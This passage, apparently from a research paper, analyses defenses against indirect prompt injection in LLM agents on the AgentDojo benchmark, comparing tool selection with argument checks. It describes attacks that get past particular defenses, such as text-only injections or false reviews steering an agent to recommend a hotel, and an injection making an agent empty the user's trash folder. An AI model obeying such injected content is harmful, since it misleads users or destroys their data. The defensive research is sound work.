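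This may explain the 20 travel cases with no comparable tool call, since pairing one such injection with the environment's 20 user tasks gives 20 cases. Neither tool selection nor a check on arguments can block this kind of attack, because it needs no tool call. An and colleagues exclude text-only attacks from IPIGuard's scope because they usually don't lead to actions in the agent's environment. That understates the harm, because the user may act on the advice and book the hotel.

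Task Shield may catch such an injection because it also examines the text the agent reads and writes. Only two of the 140 travel attacks succeeded against it on GPT-4o, so either it stopped nearly all of the hotel cases or the model ignored them. But its rule is loose for this purpose, because any score above zero passes and recommending a hotel does contribute to a request for a hotel. Task Shield may also have nothing to extract if the attacker writes a false review instead of an instruction.

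### Combining selection with call checks

Tool selection is still useful when a system checks arguments. Fan and colleagues say that PACT's guarantee doesn't cover attacks in which the agent calls a dangerous tool with trusted values. For example, an injection may be able to make an agent empty the user's trash folder without supplying any values. A selector that withholds the tool stops this attack, provided the software blocks calls to tools that weren't selected.

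Selection also reduces the number of tool descriptions the agent reads. ToolFence hides publishers' descriptions from the model that writes permissions, but the agent still reads them. A shorter tool list would also leave fewer possible calls for a slow checker such as Task Shield to review.

The combined protection from tool selection and an argument check can be roughly estimated. Perfect, enforced selection would block all but 85 of the 609 AgentDojo attacks that involve a tool call. If an argument check then let through 9% of those 85, as AuthorityFlow did on Qwen3.6-27B, about eight of the 609 attacks would succeed, or 1.3%. This assumes that the check works as well on the 85 attacks as on those AuthorityFlow was tested on, and that the selector never includes an unnecessary tool.

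The losses in utility could add up too, because a task that passes the argument check may still fail if the selector removed a tool it needed. The ToolFence, Task Shield and IPIGuard experiments compare each defense with the tool filter but don't test the two together. To limit these losses, a developer with a reliable argument check could allow a somewhat longer tool list, especially if the extra tools only read the user's own data.
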